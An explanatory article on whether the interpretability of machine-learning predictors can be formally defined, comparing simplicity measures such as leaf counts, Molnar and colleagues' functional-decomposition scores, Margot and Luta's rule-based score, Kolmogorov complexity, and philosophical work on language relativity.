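# Can the interpretability of a machine-learning predictor be formally defined? The problem of saying what makes a model simple

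## What it means to understand a predictor as a whole

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a model that a computer has fitted to data. Banks, hospitals, laboratories and regulators care about it because they have to decide whether to rely on such models. The term has no settled meaning. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, cites a dozen works that attempt a definition and chooses not to add another. A common rule of thumb is that simple models are the understandable ones. Turning that rule into a definition requires saying what makes a model simple, and there is no agreement on that.

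### From data to predictor

A bank that wants to score loan applicants for risk starts with data, the records of past borrowers. Each record contains inputs, such as income and the number of missed payments, and an outcome, whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm uses these records to adjust a model's numerical settings, called parameters, until the model's outputs are close to the recorded outcomes. The result is a trained model with fixed parameters. It returns one score for every combination of income and missed payments, and this function from inputs to outputs is the predictor. The bank then tests the predictor on borrowers whose records the algorithm didn't use, because the predictor has to work on new applicants.

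A trained model is easily confused with the predictor it computes. The trained model is a program with parts and steps, while the predictor is only the pairing of inputs with outputs, so two quite different programs can compute the same predictor. The word "model" adds to the confusion because, as Leblanc notes, authors use it for the algorithm, for the predictor and for a whole family of predictors. "Model family" is a clearer name for the last of these, which consists of all the models of one form.

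Suppose the bank's predictor is

score = 0.60 − 0.005 × income + 0.10 × missed payments,

with income in thousands and a higher score meaning more risk. An applicant who earns 40 and has missed one payment scores 0.50. This is a linear model: it adds up the inputs, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and a constant. Linear models are one of four families that the philosopher Tim Räz chose as examples of interpretable models (Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, also discusses the other three, which follow here).

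A decision tree takes each applicant through a sequence of yes/no tests that ends at a leaf, which has a fixed score. In a small tree for the bank, anyone with two or more missed payments might score 0.8, anyone else with an income under 30 would score 0.5, and the remaining applicants would score 0.2. Income doesn't affect the score of applicants with two or more missed payments, but an income under 30 raises the score of other applicants by 0.3. Statisticians call this an interaction, which means that the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

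A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces each weight in the linear model with a curve and adds the curves up. Extra income could then matter a lot at the bottom of the range and not at all at the top, but the model has no interactions between inputs. Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) allow interactions. MARS builds a sum step by step from bent lines, each flat on one side of some point and sloping on the other, and from products of bent lines. With such a product, a shortfall of income below 30 could raise the score only for applicants who have missed more than one payment.

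Neural networks are among the hardest predictors to understand as a whole. A network passes its inputs through layers of small units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. In the linear model, the weight on income directly shows how the score responds to income. In a deep network, as Räz points out, the relation between parameters and output is not straightforward, and the largest networks have billions of parameters.

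### Functional interpretability and its neighbours

Räz uses the term "functional interpretability" for how well a person understands the predictor function as a whole, meaning what it does across all its inputs. He distinguishes this from several other things that people call understanding a model.

Functional interpretability, in Räz's sense, does not require knowledge of a predictor's inner workings. In the preprint of *ML Interpretability* (2022), Räz writes that only the input-output relation is of interest and the computations are not. The published version is a little softer and includes the inner workings where they help someone understand the function. Räz also classes his notion as a variety of what Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, calls functional transparency, but the fit is loose. For Creel, functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program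 carries out. She distinguishes it from structural transparency, which is knowing how the code realises the algorithm, and from run transparency, which is knowing how the program ran on one occasion, including the hardware and data. Different algorithms can compute the same function, so a person could have functional interpretability in Räz's sense without knowing which algorithm was used.

Many techniques of explainable AI explain single predictions. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, gives a toy case from intensive care, where a model predicts kidney failure and the explanation for one patient reads 25% advanced age, 20% high blood pressure, 15% high creatinine and so on. Such an explanation is local, since the next patient may need a different one, whereas functional interpretability is global and concerns the whole predictor. This difference matters in practice when nobody can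 go through the predictions one at a time. Creel describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who were considering deep learning to sort particle collisions. Their system discards all but 100 of the 600 million events it detects each second, so an explanation of each event would be of little use to them.

Philosophers of science distinguish understanding *of* a model from understanding *with* it, which means using the model to learn about the world. Räz sets the second aside. Anscombe's quartet, an example in Leblanc, shows that someone can have the first without the second. It consists of four small data sets that yield nearly the same regression line although their plots look very different. Someone who understands the line understands the predictor equally well in all four cases, but still cannot tell which data set lies behind it. Similarly, a loan officer may know exactly how the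 bank's score responds to income without knowing whether income has anything to do with repayment.

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, draws similar divisions by sorting the questions people ask about a system, using a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr. What-questions, which correspond to functional interpretability, are about the mapping, such as which risk value the system returns for a given income, date of birth and address. How-questions are about the process inside the system. Why-questions are about the features of the world that the inputs and outputs represent, and whether the mapping follows some regularity among those features.

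It is less clear who needs the answers. Zednik thinks what-questions matter mainly to operators, such as the bank teller who enters the data, while loan applicants and examiners care about why. Räz thinks what-questions matter to many more people. He argues that an applicant who wants to challenge a prediction must first know what the prediction is. That is a weak example, because knowing one's own score is local knowledge. His better argument is that nobody can ask why a predictor behaves as it does without some idea of how it behaves. Zednik's story of the tanks, which he thinks is probably apocryphal, supports this. A network learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones by the weather, because the enemy tanks in the training photographs all stood under cloud. To catch the mistake, someone would first have to discover a fact about the function, namely that its classifications depend on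 the sky rather than the tank.

### What counts as understanding

Understanding a predictor requires more than having information about it. A table with the score for every possible applicant would answer every what-question about the bank's predictor, but nobody would understand the predictor just by having the table. Räz takes two accounts of understanding from the philosophy of science.

The first comes from Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*. They hold that to understand something is to be able to make correct "what if" inferences about what would have happened if things had been different, and about what would have to change to bring about another outcome. Someone who understands the linear score can say that ten thousand more in income lowers it by 0.05 for any applicant, and that an applicant with one more missed payment needs twenty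 thousand more in income to make up for it. Understanding comes in degrees, which depend on how many correct inferences a person can make and how precise they are. They separate this ability, which others can observe, from the feeling of having understood, which they call a highly fallible indicator, citing psychological studies in which people overestimated the depth of their own understanding.

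The second account goes back to *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003), which looked for a general criterion for when a scientific theory is intelligible. De Regt refined the criterion in a later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, and a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his wording. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. Räz applies this criterion to predictors. Someone who sees from the plot of a GAM's income curve that extra income stops affecting the prediction above a certain level has recognised such a consequence without calculating it.

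The two accounts agree about the bank's linear model but disagree about a neural network on a laptop, where the user can type in any applicant, change the income, and read off the new score. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski hold that when people reason with an external aid, the one who understands is the person and the aid together. If we count correct inferences, the user and laptop together understand the network very well, though hardly anyone in this field uses the word that way. But Kuorikoski and Ylikoski also say that understanding a model requires more than deducing single results from it. It requires the ability to adapt the model to new situations and to anticipate which ingredients fit together. The account of de Regt and Dieks excludes the laptop more directly, because running the network is exact calculation. A workable notion of understanding a predictor as a whole probably requires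 both correct answers about changes and some way of getting them other than running the program each time.

Two features of De Regt's criterion matter for a formal definition. It gives only a sufficient condition, so a theory that fails it may be intelligible in some other way, and it refers to a context. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews puts it, scientists' skills determine which qualities of a theory make it intelligible to them, so the same theory can be clear to one group and opaque to another. Räz accepts that understanding involves a subject, but he requires a way of grasping a model that people can teach, learn and check with one another, which rules out a private sense of clarity.

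### What a formal criterion would have to do

A formal criterion of interpretability is a precisely stated condition or measure that determines whether, or how far, a predictor is interpretable. It could be a yes/no condition, an ordering based on whether one predictor is at least as interpretable as another, which may leave some pairs unranked, or a graded measure that gives every predictor a number. A graded measure yields an ordering and, with a threshold *d*, a yes/no condition under which a predictor is interpretable if and only if its degree is at least *d*. A yes/no condition does not yield a graded measure, because it does not distinguish between predictors that are both interpretable.

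Räz prefers a graded notion of interpretability, and decision trees illustrate why. People can understand a tree with three leaves as a whole, but not one with fifty thousand. A yes/no condition requires a cutoff between the two, and there seems to be no principled way to choose it. A graded notion avoids this problem by treating interpretability as decreasing as the tree grows.

Whatever its form, there are four things one would want of such a criterion.

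- **It compares different model families.** The number of leaves ranks trees among themselves, and the number of non-zero weights ranks linear models. Neither count helps a bank that has to choose between a tree with ten leaves and a linear model with ten inputs.
- **It does not change with an arbitrary choice of representation.** A representation is a way of writing a function down, and one function has many. The small tree above tests missed payments first and has three leaves. If it tested income first, it would need four leaves to give every applicant the same score. The predictor is the same in both cases, so a bare count of leaves measures the drawing.
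- **It tracks what people understand.** A criterion that ranked predictors in an order unrelated to anyone's ability to reason about them would be a definition of something else.
- **It can be computed.** Given a trained model, somebody has to be able to work out the verdict with reasonable effort.

These requirements are in tension. People understand a function through some representation of it, and Räz finds that the interpretability of trees is closely tied to the way they are written. A criterion that ignores representation may therefore fail to capture what people understand. De Regt requires only that a theory be intelligible in one or more of its representations, which suggests that one could judge a predictor by its most intelligible representation. But finding that representation requires a search, which may take a great deal of computation.

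The third requirement is also hard to meet together with the fourth. One could define a predictor's interpretability as the share of what-if questions about it that people answer correctly, and researchers have run experiments of roughly this kind to test what they call simulatability. That definition would track understanding almost by construction, but it would require a new experiment for every model. Leblanc treats interpretability as relative to a judge, the person who evaluates the predictor, and concludes that it is an opinion that nobody can compute objectively. That doesn't follow if understanding is an ability, because two judges who differ in what they can do with a predictor can still take the same test. A weaker version of Leblanc's point still holds, since the test result depends on the person as well as the predictor.

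Researchers and philosophers have taken five positions on whether there can be a formal criterion for interpretability. The first is that simplicity can be measured on a single scale, and that simpler predictors are more interpretable. Räz holds the second, that each model family is interpretable in its own way, which can be stated clearly for that family but not as a degree on a scale shared by all. The third defines interpretability by how hard it is, computationally, to answer questions about a model. The fourth is that a definition must specify who is to understand the model. The fifth is that no general definition is needed, because people want interpretability to serve other goals and can pursue those directly.

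## The view that simplicity can be measured on one scale

Within one model family, it is fairly easy to tell which of two models is simpler by counting leaves or non-zero weights. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) lists the number of decision rules, the depth of a tree and the number of non-zero coefficients among the usual measures of interpretability. Such counts also make sense if understanding a predictor means being able to answer what-if questions about it. Each extra weight in the bank's linear model gives the loan officer another effect to remember, and each extra leaf in a tree adds another group of applicants with its own score.

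Counting a tree's leaves and counting the questions needed to reach them can lead to different conclusions about its simplicity. In a tree with eight leaves, every applicant may face three questions, or the tree may be so lopsided that some face seven, and it isn't obvious that the two trees are equally simple. But these are details, and almost nobody doubts that cutting a tree from fifty leaves to five makes it easier to understand.

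A common scale for all model families seems like the natural next step. Most people would agree that a three-leaf tree is easier to understand than a linear model with five hundred inputs, and that the bank's two-input linear model is easier to understand than a tree with fifty thousand leaves. If these comparisons make sense, they must rest on something that trees and linear models share. Both compute a function from inputs to outputs, so a researcher could measure the shape of that function and ignore how the model computes it. A researcher could also translate every model into a common language and measure the length of the translation. Supporters of a single scale have tried both approaches.

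### Measuring the shape of the function

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, measure the function. Their method needs no access to the inside of a model, only the ability to feed it inputs and look at the outputs. It splits the predictor into three parts:

prediction = average prediction + one curve for each input + remainder.

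The curve for income shows how the predictions respond to income on average. The method divides the range of incomes into short intervals. For the applicants in each interval, it moves income from the lower end to the upper end, keeps their other inputs fixed, and averages the resulting changes in the prediction. It then adds up these averages from the lowest income to the highest and shifts the resulting curve so that its mean is zero. The remainder, which is whatever the sum of the curves misses, consists of interactions.

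Molnar and colleagues take three measurements from this decomposition.

The number of features used is the simplest measure. For each feature, the procedure draws a sample of records, replaces the feature's value with a different one from elsewhere in the data, and checks whether any prediction changes. If one does, the model uses that feature. On Boston house-price data, the procedure always found the right number for linear models. For decision trees, it was off by an average of 0.28 features with samples of 10 records and by 0 with samples of 500.

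Interaction strength compares the predictor with the sum of its curves. It is the ratio

sum of (prediction − sum of curves)² ÷ sum of (prediction − average prediction)²,

with both sums running over the records and the average prediction included in the sum of curves. A linear model or a GAM scores 0, because its curves add up to the whole predictor. A score of 0.25 means that the curves fail to account for a quarter of the variation in the predictions.

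Main effect complexity measures how bent the curves are. Each curve is approximated with straight segments, adding more until they capture 95% of its variance. The curve's score is the number of segments plus the number of non-zero slopes, minus one. A straight line scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A single step, which takes two flat segments, also scores 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. The model's score is the average of its curves' scores, with more weight given to curves with more variance.

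The measures do well on some comparisons that counting parts could not settle. Molnar and colleagues applied them to seven kinds of model on four data sets. One was the random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees and can represent strong interactions. On bike-rental data, its interaction strength was only 0.06, so its predictions were close to a sum of curves. On superconductor data, its interaction strength was 0.25, and it had about half the squared error of a linear model. On data about the age of abalone, a shellfish, the forest tied for the lowest error with a support vector machine, another flexible kind of model. But the support vector machine had an interaction strength of 0.12, compared with the forest's 0.30, and its curves were practically straight lines. Someone who wanted to understand the predictor would have good reason to prefer the support vector machine,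 even though the two models have no parts in common to count.

Low interaction strength also makes summaries more trustworthy. Molnar and colleagues compared a linear model, a support vector machine and a set of boosted trees (small trees fitted in sequence, each correcting the errors so far) in a simulation with 500 data points and four inputs. As interaction strength rose, the average curve for an input became a worse guide to how individual predictions responded to that input. When interactions are strong, a loan officer who concludes from such a curve that higher income lowers the risk score could be wrong about many applicants.

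The results are less convincing for small trees. People can read a tree with four leaves at a glance but cannot read a forest. The tree, limited to two questions per case, used fewer features than the forest on all four data sets (3 against 81 on the superconductor data) and mostly scored lower on the other two measures. On the abalone data, however, its main effect complexity was 3.0, against 1.7 for the forest, even though it used a single input. This is because four flat segments score 4 + 0 − 1 = 3. On the superconductor data, its interaction strength was 0.22, almost as high as the forest's. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend only on the function, not on whether the model has a structure, such as a tree, that people find easy to follow.

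In April 2019 Molnar and colleagues called the first version of their paper *Quantifying Interpretability of Arbitrary Machine Learning Models Through Functional Decomposition*. By September they had replaced "interpretability" in the title with "model complexity". In the later version they claim that low scores make plots and other after-the-fact descriptions of a model shorter and more reliable. This claim is more modest than saying that the scores measure how well people understand the model, and the experiments support it better.

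### From three numbers to one

Measuring a model's number of features, the strength of their interactions and the complexity of their individual effects does not yet give a single scale of simplicity. Molnar and colleagues ran an automated search for models that predict the quality of 4,870 white wines with low error and low values on all three measures. The search returned 27 models, each a different compromise. One was a support vector machine that used all 11 features, with no interactions and only linear effects. Another was a decision tree that used only 4 features, with an interaction strength of 0.2 and a main effect complexity of 2. Their errors were nearly the same, at 0.58 and 0.59 points on a ten-point scale. To say which is simpler, one has to decide how many features an interaction is worth, which the measurements do not determine. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization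 in Machine Learning* (2022), an overview that discusses these measures, calls quantifying interpretability "not straightforward" and describes the number of features as the popular substitute.

Some researchers have combined the numbers anyway. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* describes a formula that returns a score between 0 and 1. It depends on how many "cognitive chunks", or separate pieces of information, appear in the input and the output, and on how much they interact. Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, work out a combined score for models that consist of if-then rules, which include decision trees, since each leaf amounts to a rule. Their score has three components, each between 0 and 1:

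- **Predictivity** is 1 minus the model's error divided by the error of a trivial baseline, such as always predicting the average.
- **Stability** is the overlap between the rules that an algorithm produces from two separate samples of the same data. It equals twice the number of shared rules divided by the total number of rules in the two sets.
- **Simplicity** starts from the total length of the rules, counting every condition in every rule. The shortest total among the competing algorithms, divided by the algorithm's own total, gives its score.

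The interpretability score is a weighted sum of the three, and Margot and Luta give each a weight of one third. They compared five algorithms on six data sets with numerical outcomes. SIRUS, an algorithm designed to produce stable rules, had the highest score on all six. RuleFit was the most accurate on five of the six, but it produced many rules, which changed a great deal from sample to sample, and it had the lowest score on every data set. For classification, Margot and Luta name RIPPER as the most interpretable of three algorithms, but in the scores they report, an ordinary classification tree ranks above it on two of the three data sets.

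The ranking of two models can depend on the weights. On a data set about computer performance, SIRUS scores 0.57 and RuleFit 0.41. If an analyst gave predictivity a weight of 0.8 and the other components 0.1 each, RuleFit would score 0.79 and SIRUS 0.49. Margot and Luta let analysts choose the weights to suit their goals, which is reasonable for choosing an algorithm but means the formula alone does not determine which model is more interpretable.

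The components also measure different things. Predictivity depends on the data as well as the predictor, so the bank's tree would count as less interpretable in a recession that made its scores inaccurate, even though people would understand it as well as before. Stability is a property of the learning algorithm, so two algorithms could produce the same predictor but have different stability scores. Only simplicity concerns how easy the rules are to follow, and it depends on how the tree is drawn. The bank's three-leaf tree, which tests missed payments first, has one rule with one condition and two rules with two, for a total of 5. The version that tests income first has four rules with two conditions each, for a total of 8, yet it gives every applicant the same score as the first tree does.

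Margot and Luta acknowledge further limits of their simplicity score. It treats a hundred rules with one condition each the same as one rule with a hundred conditions. It is also meaningful only within a particular comparison. Adding an algorithm whose rules total half the length of the previous shortest set would halve every other algorithm's score, even though their models hadn't changed.

### Measuring the length of a program

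The second approach, translation into a common language, has a well-developed mathematical theory. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that computes it. A decision tree can be written as a program of nested if-statements, a linear model as a line of arithmetic, and a neural network as a few loops and a long list of numbers. Since the measure depends only on the function and not on how the original model was written, both drawings of the bank's tree have the same complexity, and so does a neural network that gives every applicant the same scores. No other measure so far compares all model families while ignoring the choice of representation so completely.

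The obvious worry is that the programming language is itself a choice of representation. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Take two general-purpose languages, A and B. Someone can write an interpreter for B in A, which is a program that reads programs in B and runs them. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest B program for a function gives an A program for the same function. Its length is the length of the B program plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, so

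|K_A(f) − K_B(f)| ≤ c,

where K_A(f) and K_B(f) are the complexities of the function f in the two languages. The constant c depends on the languages but not on f. Changing the language therefore changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount.

The link between interpretability and program length still has supporters. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, describe interpretability as analogous to a model's description length and refer to Kolmogorov complexity. Their notion is broader than functional interpretability because it covers a model's inner workings as well as its input-output relation. They also hold that interpretability depends mainly on a model's form rather than its parameter values. For example, Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whatever the value of the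 gravitational constant, although special values such as zero can make a model simpler.

This is a sensible amendment to program length. Taken literally, Kolmogorov complexity goes up if the bank changes its income weight from 0.005 to 0.00517342, because the program has more digits, but the new score is no harder to understand. However, a measure of simplicity can't consider only a model's form. A few lines can describe the form of a neural network with a billion parameters, and nearly everything that distinguishes one such network from another is in the values. The measure therefore has to include the number of parameters, even if it ignores their digits. Gambhir and colleagues cite this number when they place deep networks near the bottom of their ranking. They put simple fitted formulas at the top, ensembles of decision trees somewhat below, and models that the user cannot access at all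 in last place. They call the ranking subjective, because users decide what they can interpret.

One of their own comparisons weakens the analogy with description length. They say that predicting a deep network by inspecting its code is like predicting a pseudo-random number generator, which is possible in principle and hopeless in practice. But a pseudo-random number generator can be a very short program. If short programs can be that hard to predict, a low Kolmogorov complexity does not guarantee that anyone can anticipate what the function will do.

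Another problem with Kolmogorov complexity is that no program can compute it, which *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) calls a major drawback. The theory usually deals with strings of symbols, but a predictor with finitely many possible inputs can be written as a string by listing its outputs in a fixed order. Suppose a program could compute the complexity of any string. A second program could then use it to check all strings in order of length and print the first one with a complexity above a billion bits. If the two programs together are shorter than a billion bits, they have printed a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. If they are longer, a large enough threshold leads to the same contradiction.

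Defenders can reply that an estimate is often enough. Any program that computes the predictor sets an upper limit on its complexity, and compression software can look for shorter ones. But failing to find a short program doesn't prove that a predictor is complex, so the estimates may rank two predictors in the wrong order. A better reply is to make the measure computable by using a more limited language, such as decision trees over yes/no features, where one can in principle search through all trees from the smallest upwards until one computes the predictor. But the invariance theorem then no longer applies, since its proof requires each language to be able to interpret the other, and a decision tree can't interpret general programs.

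The constant in the theorem is the more serious problem for interpretability. A predictor with five yes/no features has 32 possible inputs, so a list of 32 answers describes it completely. A program can store this list and look up the answer, so no such predictor needs much more than 32 bits plus a fixed overhead for the lookup. The complexities of these predictors therefore differ by at most about 32 bits, roughly the size of four typed characters. An interpreter for another general-purpose language is normally much longer than that, so changing the language could completely reorder the predictors without violating the theorem.

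Researchers who apply the theory to short strings face the same difficulty. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) points out that the constant can be arbitrarily large and that no machine is the objective default for computing a string's complexity. *LT^2C^2* (2013) adds that, for any given string, some machine gives it minimal complexity.

The usual answer is that the constant hardly matters for long strings. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) makes this point, but adds that the constant can have a very large effect on short ones. The answer holds for large models. A neural network with a billion unrelated parameters will count as more complex than a ten-leaf tree in any ordinary programming language, but hardly anyone needs a measure to make that comparison. The difficult choices are between models small enough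 to read, where the theorem doesn't help. One can still pick a reference machine by convention and estimate a string's complexity from how often small machines of that type print it. This makes the numbers definite, but gives no reason to expect them to match what people find easy to understand.

### The same functions in different families

The difficulty appears even without Kolmogorov complexity, when one writes a few small functions as decision trees and as linear models. For functions with yes/no answers, the table below replaces the linear model with a linear threshold rule, which returns yes when a weighted sum of the inputs reaches a fixed value. In the last two rows, a model's worst-case error is the largest gap between its output and the function at any point. The last column gives Molnar and colleagues' interaction strength, assuming that the inputs are independent and evenly distributed.

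| Function | Linear model or threshold rule | Decision tree | Interaction strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 5 yes/no features are true | One rule with 5 weights | 20 leaves | 0.30 |
| An odd number of 5 yes/no features are true | Impossible | 32 leaves | 1 |
| If x1 then x2, else x3 | Impossible | 4 leaves | 0.50 |
| X1 + X2, each between 0 and 1 | Exact, with 2 weights | At least 10,000 leaves for a worst-case error of 0.01 | 0 |
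| A step from 0 to 1 | Worst-case error of at least 0.5 | 2 leaves | 0 |

The majority function on five true-or-false features returns yes when at least three are true. A threshold rule computes it by giving each feature a weight of 1 and returning yes when the sum reaches 3. A decision tree can return yes only after three features have tested true, because the untested ones might all be false. Two inputs with exactly three true features can therefore share a yes-leaf only if those three features are the same, which makes them the same input. There are ten such inputs, one for each way to choose three features out of five, so the tree needs at least ten yes-leaves. The same argument for inputs with exactly three false features gives at least ten no-leaves. A tree that tests the features in order and stops once three answers agree has exactly 20 leaves, so 20 is the minimum. With 11 features,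 the tree needs 462 leaves of each kind, or 924 in total, while the threshold rule needs only 11 weights.

**Odd number.** The correct answer is yes when an odd number of the five features are true. If a tree stopped before testing all five, changing an untested feature would change the correct answer but not the leaf. Every path must therefore test every feature, which takes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 leaves. No threshold rule can compute the function. Suppose one did, with threshold t and weights w1 and w2 on the first two features, and keep the other three false. When both features are false, the sum is 0 and the answer is no, so t is greater than 0. When only one is true, the answer is yes, so w1 and w2 are each at least t. When both are true, their sum is at least 2t, which is more than t, so the rule returns yes although the correct answer is no.

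However, a very short program can compute this function by counting the true features, dividing by two, and returning yes if there is a remainder. The same program works for a hundred features, where a tree would need 2 to the power of 100 leaves. The short description also helps people, who can see from it at once that changing any single feature reverses the answer. Program length is therefore a more sensible measure of simplicity here than the number of leaves.

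The function "if x1 then x2, else x3" can be computed by a tree with four leaves, which tests x1 first and then x2 or x3. No smaller tree works, because the answer depends on all three features, and a tree with at least three tests has at least four leaves. No threshold rule can compute the function. If one did, the weighted sum would be at least t when only x1 and x2 are true and when only x3 is true, since the answer is yes for both inputs. Adding the two sums shows that w1 + w2 + w3 is at least 2t. But the answer is no when only x1 and x3 are true and when only x2 is true, so those sums are each below t, and adding them shows that w1 + w2 + w3 is less than 2t, which is a contradiction.

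A linear model computes the sum X1 + X2 exactly. A decision tree can only approximate it, because each leaf gives one constant value over a rectangle of the unit square. On a rectangle with sides a and b, the sum varies by a + b, so even the best constant is wrong by (a + b) ÷ 2 somewhere. Keeping the error within 0.01 requires a + b to be at most 0.02. The largest such rectangle is a square with sides of 0.01 and an area of 0.0001, so the tree needs at least 10,000 leaves to cover the unit square.

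A decision tree with one question and two leaves can exactly compute a function that steps from 0 to 1. A straight line cannot, because it has almost the same value just before the step as just after it. On at least one side, its error is therefore at least 0.5 or arbitrarily close to it.

The two families therefore disagree about which functions are simple. The function "if x1 then x2, else x3" needs far fewer leaves than majority, but a threshold rule expresses majority easily and cannot express the other function at all. The sum and the step are also ranked in opposite orders by the two families. Scoring each function by its smallest representation in either family doesn't resolve the disagreement, because one then has to decide whether five weights are more or less complex than four leaves.

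Interaction strength produces another order. Changing one feature affects the majority only when the other four are split two against two, which happens in 6 of 16 cases, so each feature has an average effect of 3/8. A yes/no feature with average effect d contributes d²/4 to the variance, so the five features together contribute 45/256. The total variance is 1/4, so the curves account for about 70% of it and leave an interaction strength of 0.30. In the four-leaf rule "if x1 then x2, else x3", x2 and x3 each matter half the time and the effects of x1 cancel out on average, so the curves account for only half the variance. For the odd-number function, all the average effects cancel out, and all the variance comes from interaction. On this measure majority is simpler than the four-leaf rule, the reverse of the order by leaves.

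The sum and the step are about equally simple by Molnar and colleagues' measures, since both have straight or flat curves with a complexity of 1 and no interactions. But this result also depends on a choice of language, because they describe curves in straight segments, which suits lines and steps. They note that the measure does not allow for seasonal patterns. A wave that repeats every year would need many segments, even though a short formula describes it.

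### Simplicity and the language of description

Philosophers met the same problem in scientific theories long before anyone worried about interpreting neural networks. Harman (1988), in *The Simplest Hypothesis*, starts with a scientist who has a few data points that fit F(X) = 2X. They also fit

F(X) = 2X + (X − 1)(X − 3)(X − 4)(X − 9),

because the long product is zero at every point in the data. The first hypothesis is plainly simpler, and it takes fewer symbols to write. But the scientist could introduce a new symbol, $, for the whole operation on the right, and write the second hypothesis as F(X) = 2$X. Counting symbols then no longer separates the two, and Harman sees no objective way to decide which symbols are abbreviations and which are basic.

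Nelson Goodman gave the problem its best-known form. Harman's version defines an object as "grue" if someone observes it before the year 2000 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. "Bleen" is the same with the colours exchanged. Before 2000, every observed green emerald was also grue, so the evidence supported "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Goodman argued that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. To someone who starts with "green" and "blue", the second hypothesis seems more complicated because the definition of "grue" includes a date. But someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green", as grue if observed before 2000 and bleen otherwise.

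The same reversal works for decision trees. Take two yes/no features, x1 and x2, and define a new feature y that is true when exactly one of them is true. A tree that tests x1 and x2 needs four leaves to compute y and two to compute x2. If the data set records x1 and y instead, a tree needs two leaves for y and four for x2, because x2 is true when exactly one of x1 and y is true. The two data sets contain the same information, and nothing in the functions makes one set of features more basic than the other. Analysts often create new features, as when a bank replaces debt and income with the ratio between them, and each time they change which predictors have small trees.

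The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* calls this problem language relativity. It affects any account of simplicity based on how concisely a theory's principles can be stated. The entry gives a partial answer from information theory, where some measures become independent of the language in the limit of long descriptions. The invariance theorem provides the same kind of guarantee, with the same weakness for models that people can read.

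A more promising reply is that not all languages are equally good candidates, because people actually use some of them. Goodman himself argued that people are entitled to prefer "green" to "grue" because they have long used "green", and not "grue", to make predictions about things they have not yet seen. Harman thinks this risks triviality, since it may mean only that people have predicted in the ways they have predicted. He also considers counting symbols in a person's inner language of thought, but finds that this fails for the same reason as counting symbols on paper, because the person could adopt a mental symbol for $ as well. *LT^2C^2* is more optimistic about this approach and constructs a language of thought in which Kolmogorov complexity is computable.

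Harman proposes measuring simplicity by how much work it takes to use a hypothesis. To find 2$7, a person has to unpack the symbol and work through several steps to reach −130, whereas anyone who knows the multiplication table sees at once that 2 × 7 is 14. A new notation does not shorten the longer calculation unless it lets people skip steps. Harman therefore counts the immediately obvious steps between a hypothesis and the things a person wants to know. People usually want to know whether emeralds are green, not whether they are grue, so the hypothesis about green takes fewer steps.

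Of the replies to language relativity, this one fits interpretability best. It ties simplicity to the ability to draw conclusions, which understanding a predictor requires. It explains why a short program that generates pseudo-random numbers is hard to understand, because its later outputs take many steps to work out. It also gives a loan officer a reason to prefer a tree that tests income over one of the same size that tests an artificial combination of inputs, because the officer's questions are about income.

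The drawback is that simplicity then depends on the person. Harman accepts this, noting that hypotheses involving multiplication become simpler for people once they have learned to multiply. In *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, Hooker and Hooker (2017) imagine a Martian who is comfortable with an account of gravity that runs to hundreds of pages, and ask whether the Martian has an interpretable model. If the privileged language is the one its users find easy, the model is interpretable to the Martian but not to human readers. A defender of the single scale can calibrate it to human beings alone. That would work if people differed little in what they find obvious, compared with how much models differ in the work they demand. But a statistician who reads interaction terms every day and a bank teller who has never seen one may well differ too much for that.

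## The view that each model family is interpretable in its own way

A common scale of simplicity may fail because people differ in what they find obvious. It may also fail for a single reader. Räz argues that a person grasps a linear model in one way and a decision tree in another, so no single property makes both easy to understand. But he thinks we can say fairly clearly what makes the models within one family interpretable.

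Some researchers already assume that each model family is interpretable in its own way. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa et al. (2026) compare different kinds of model on accuracy and computing time, but decline to compare their interpretability directly. They count non-zero coefficients for linear models and nodes for trees, and keep the two counts separate. Räz gives an argument for keeping such measures separate.

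### Reading a formula and reading a partition

Räz identifies four properties that help people interpret a linear model. Its graph is flat, a line for one input and a plane for two. Each weight gives the strength of one input's effect. The effects add up, so each input can be studied separately. A given change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere, which is true only of linear models.

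Because of this last property, a reader can work out the whole function from its behaviour around one point. Suppose a loan officer enters an applicant who earns 40 and has missed one payment, and the bank's linear model returns 0.50. With an income of 50 the score is 0.45, and with an income of 40 and two missed payments it is 0.60. The officer can calculate any applicant's score from these three, but only by already knowing that the model has a linear form, which three scores can't establish. Räz thinks the literature on understanding has given too little weight to form, compared with manipulation and visualisation.

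The formula for a decision tree looks quite different from a weighted sum:

f(x) = c1 × I(x is in R1) + … + cm × I(x is in Rm).

The R's are regions that together cover all possible inputs, the c's are the scores in those regions, and I equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the bank's three-leaf tree, R1 contains the applicants with two or more missed payments, and c1 is 0.8. A reader can't use the formula without knowing where the regions are, and needs the drawing of the tree to find them.

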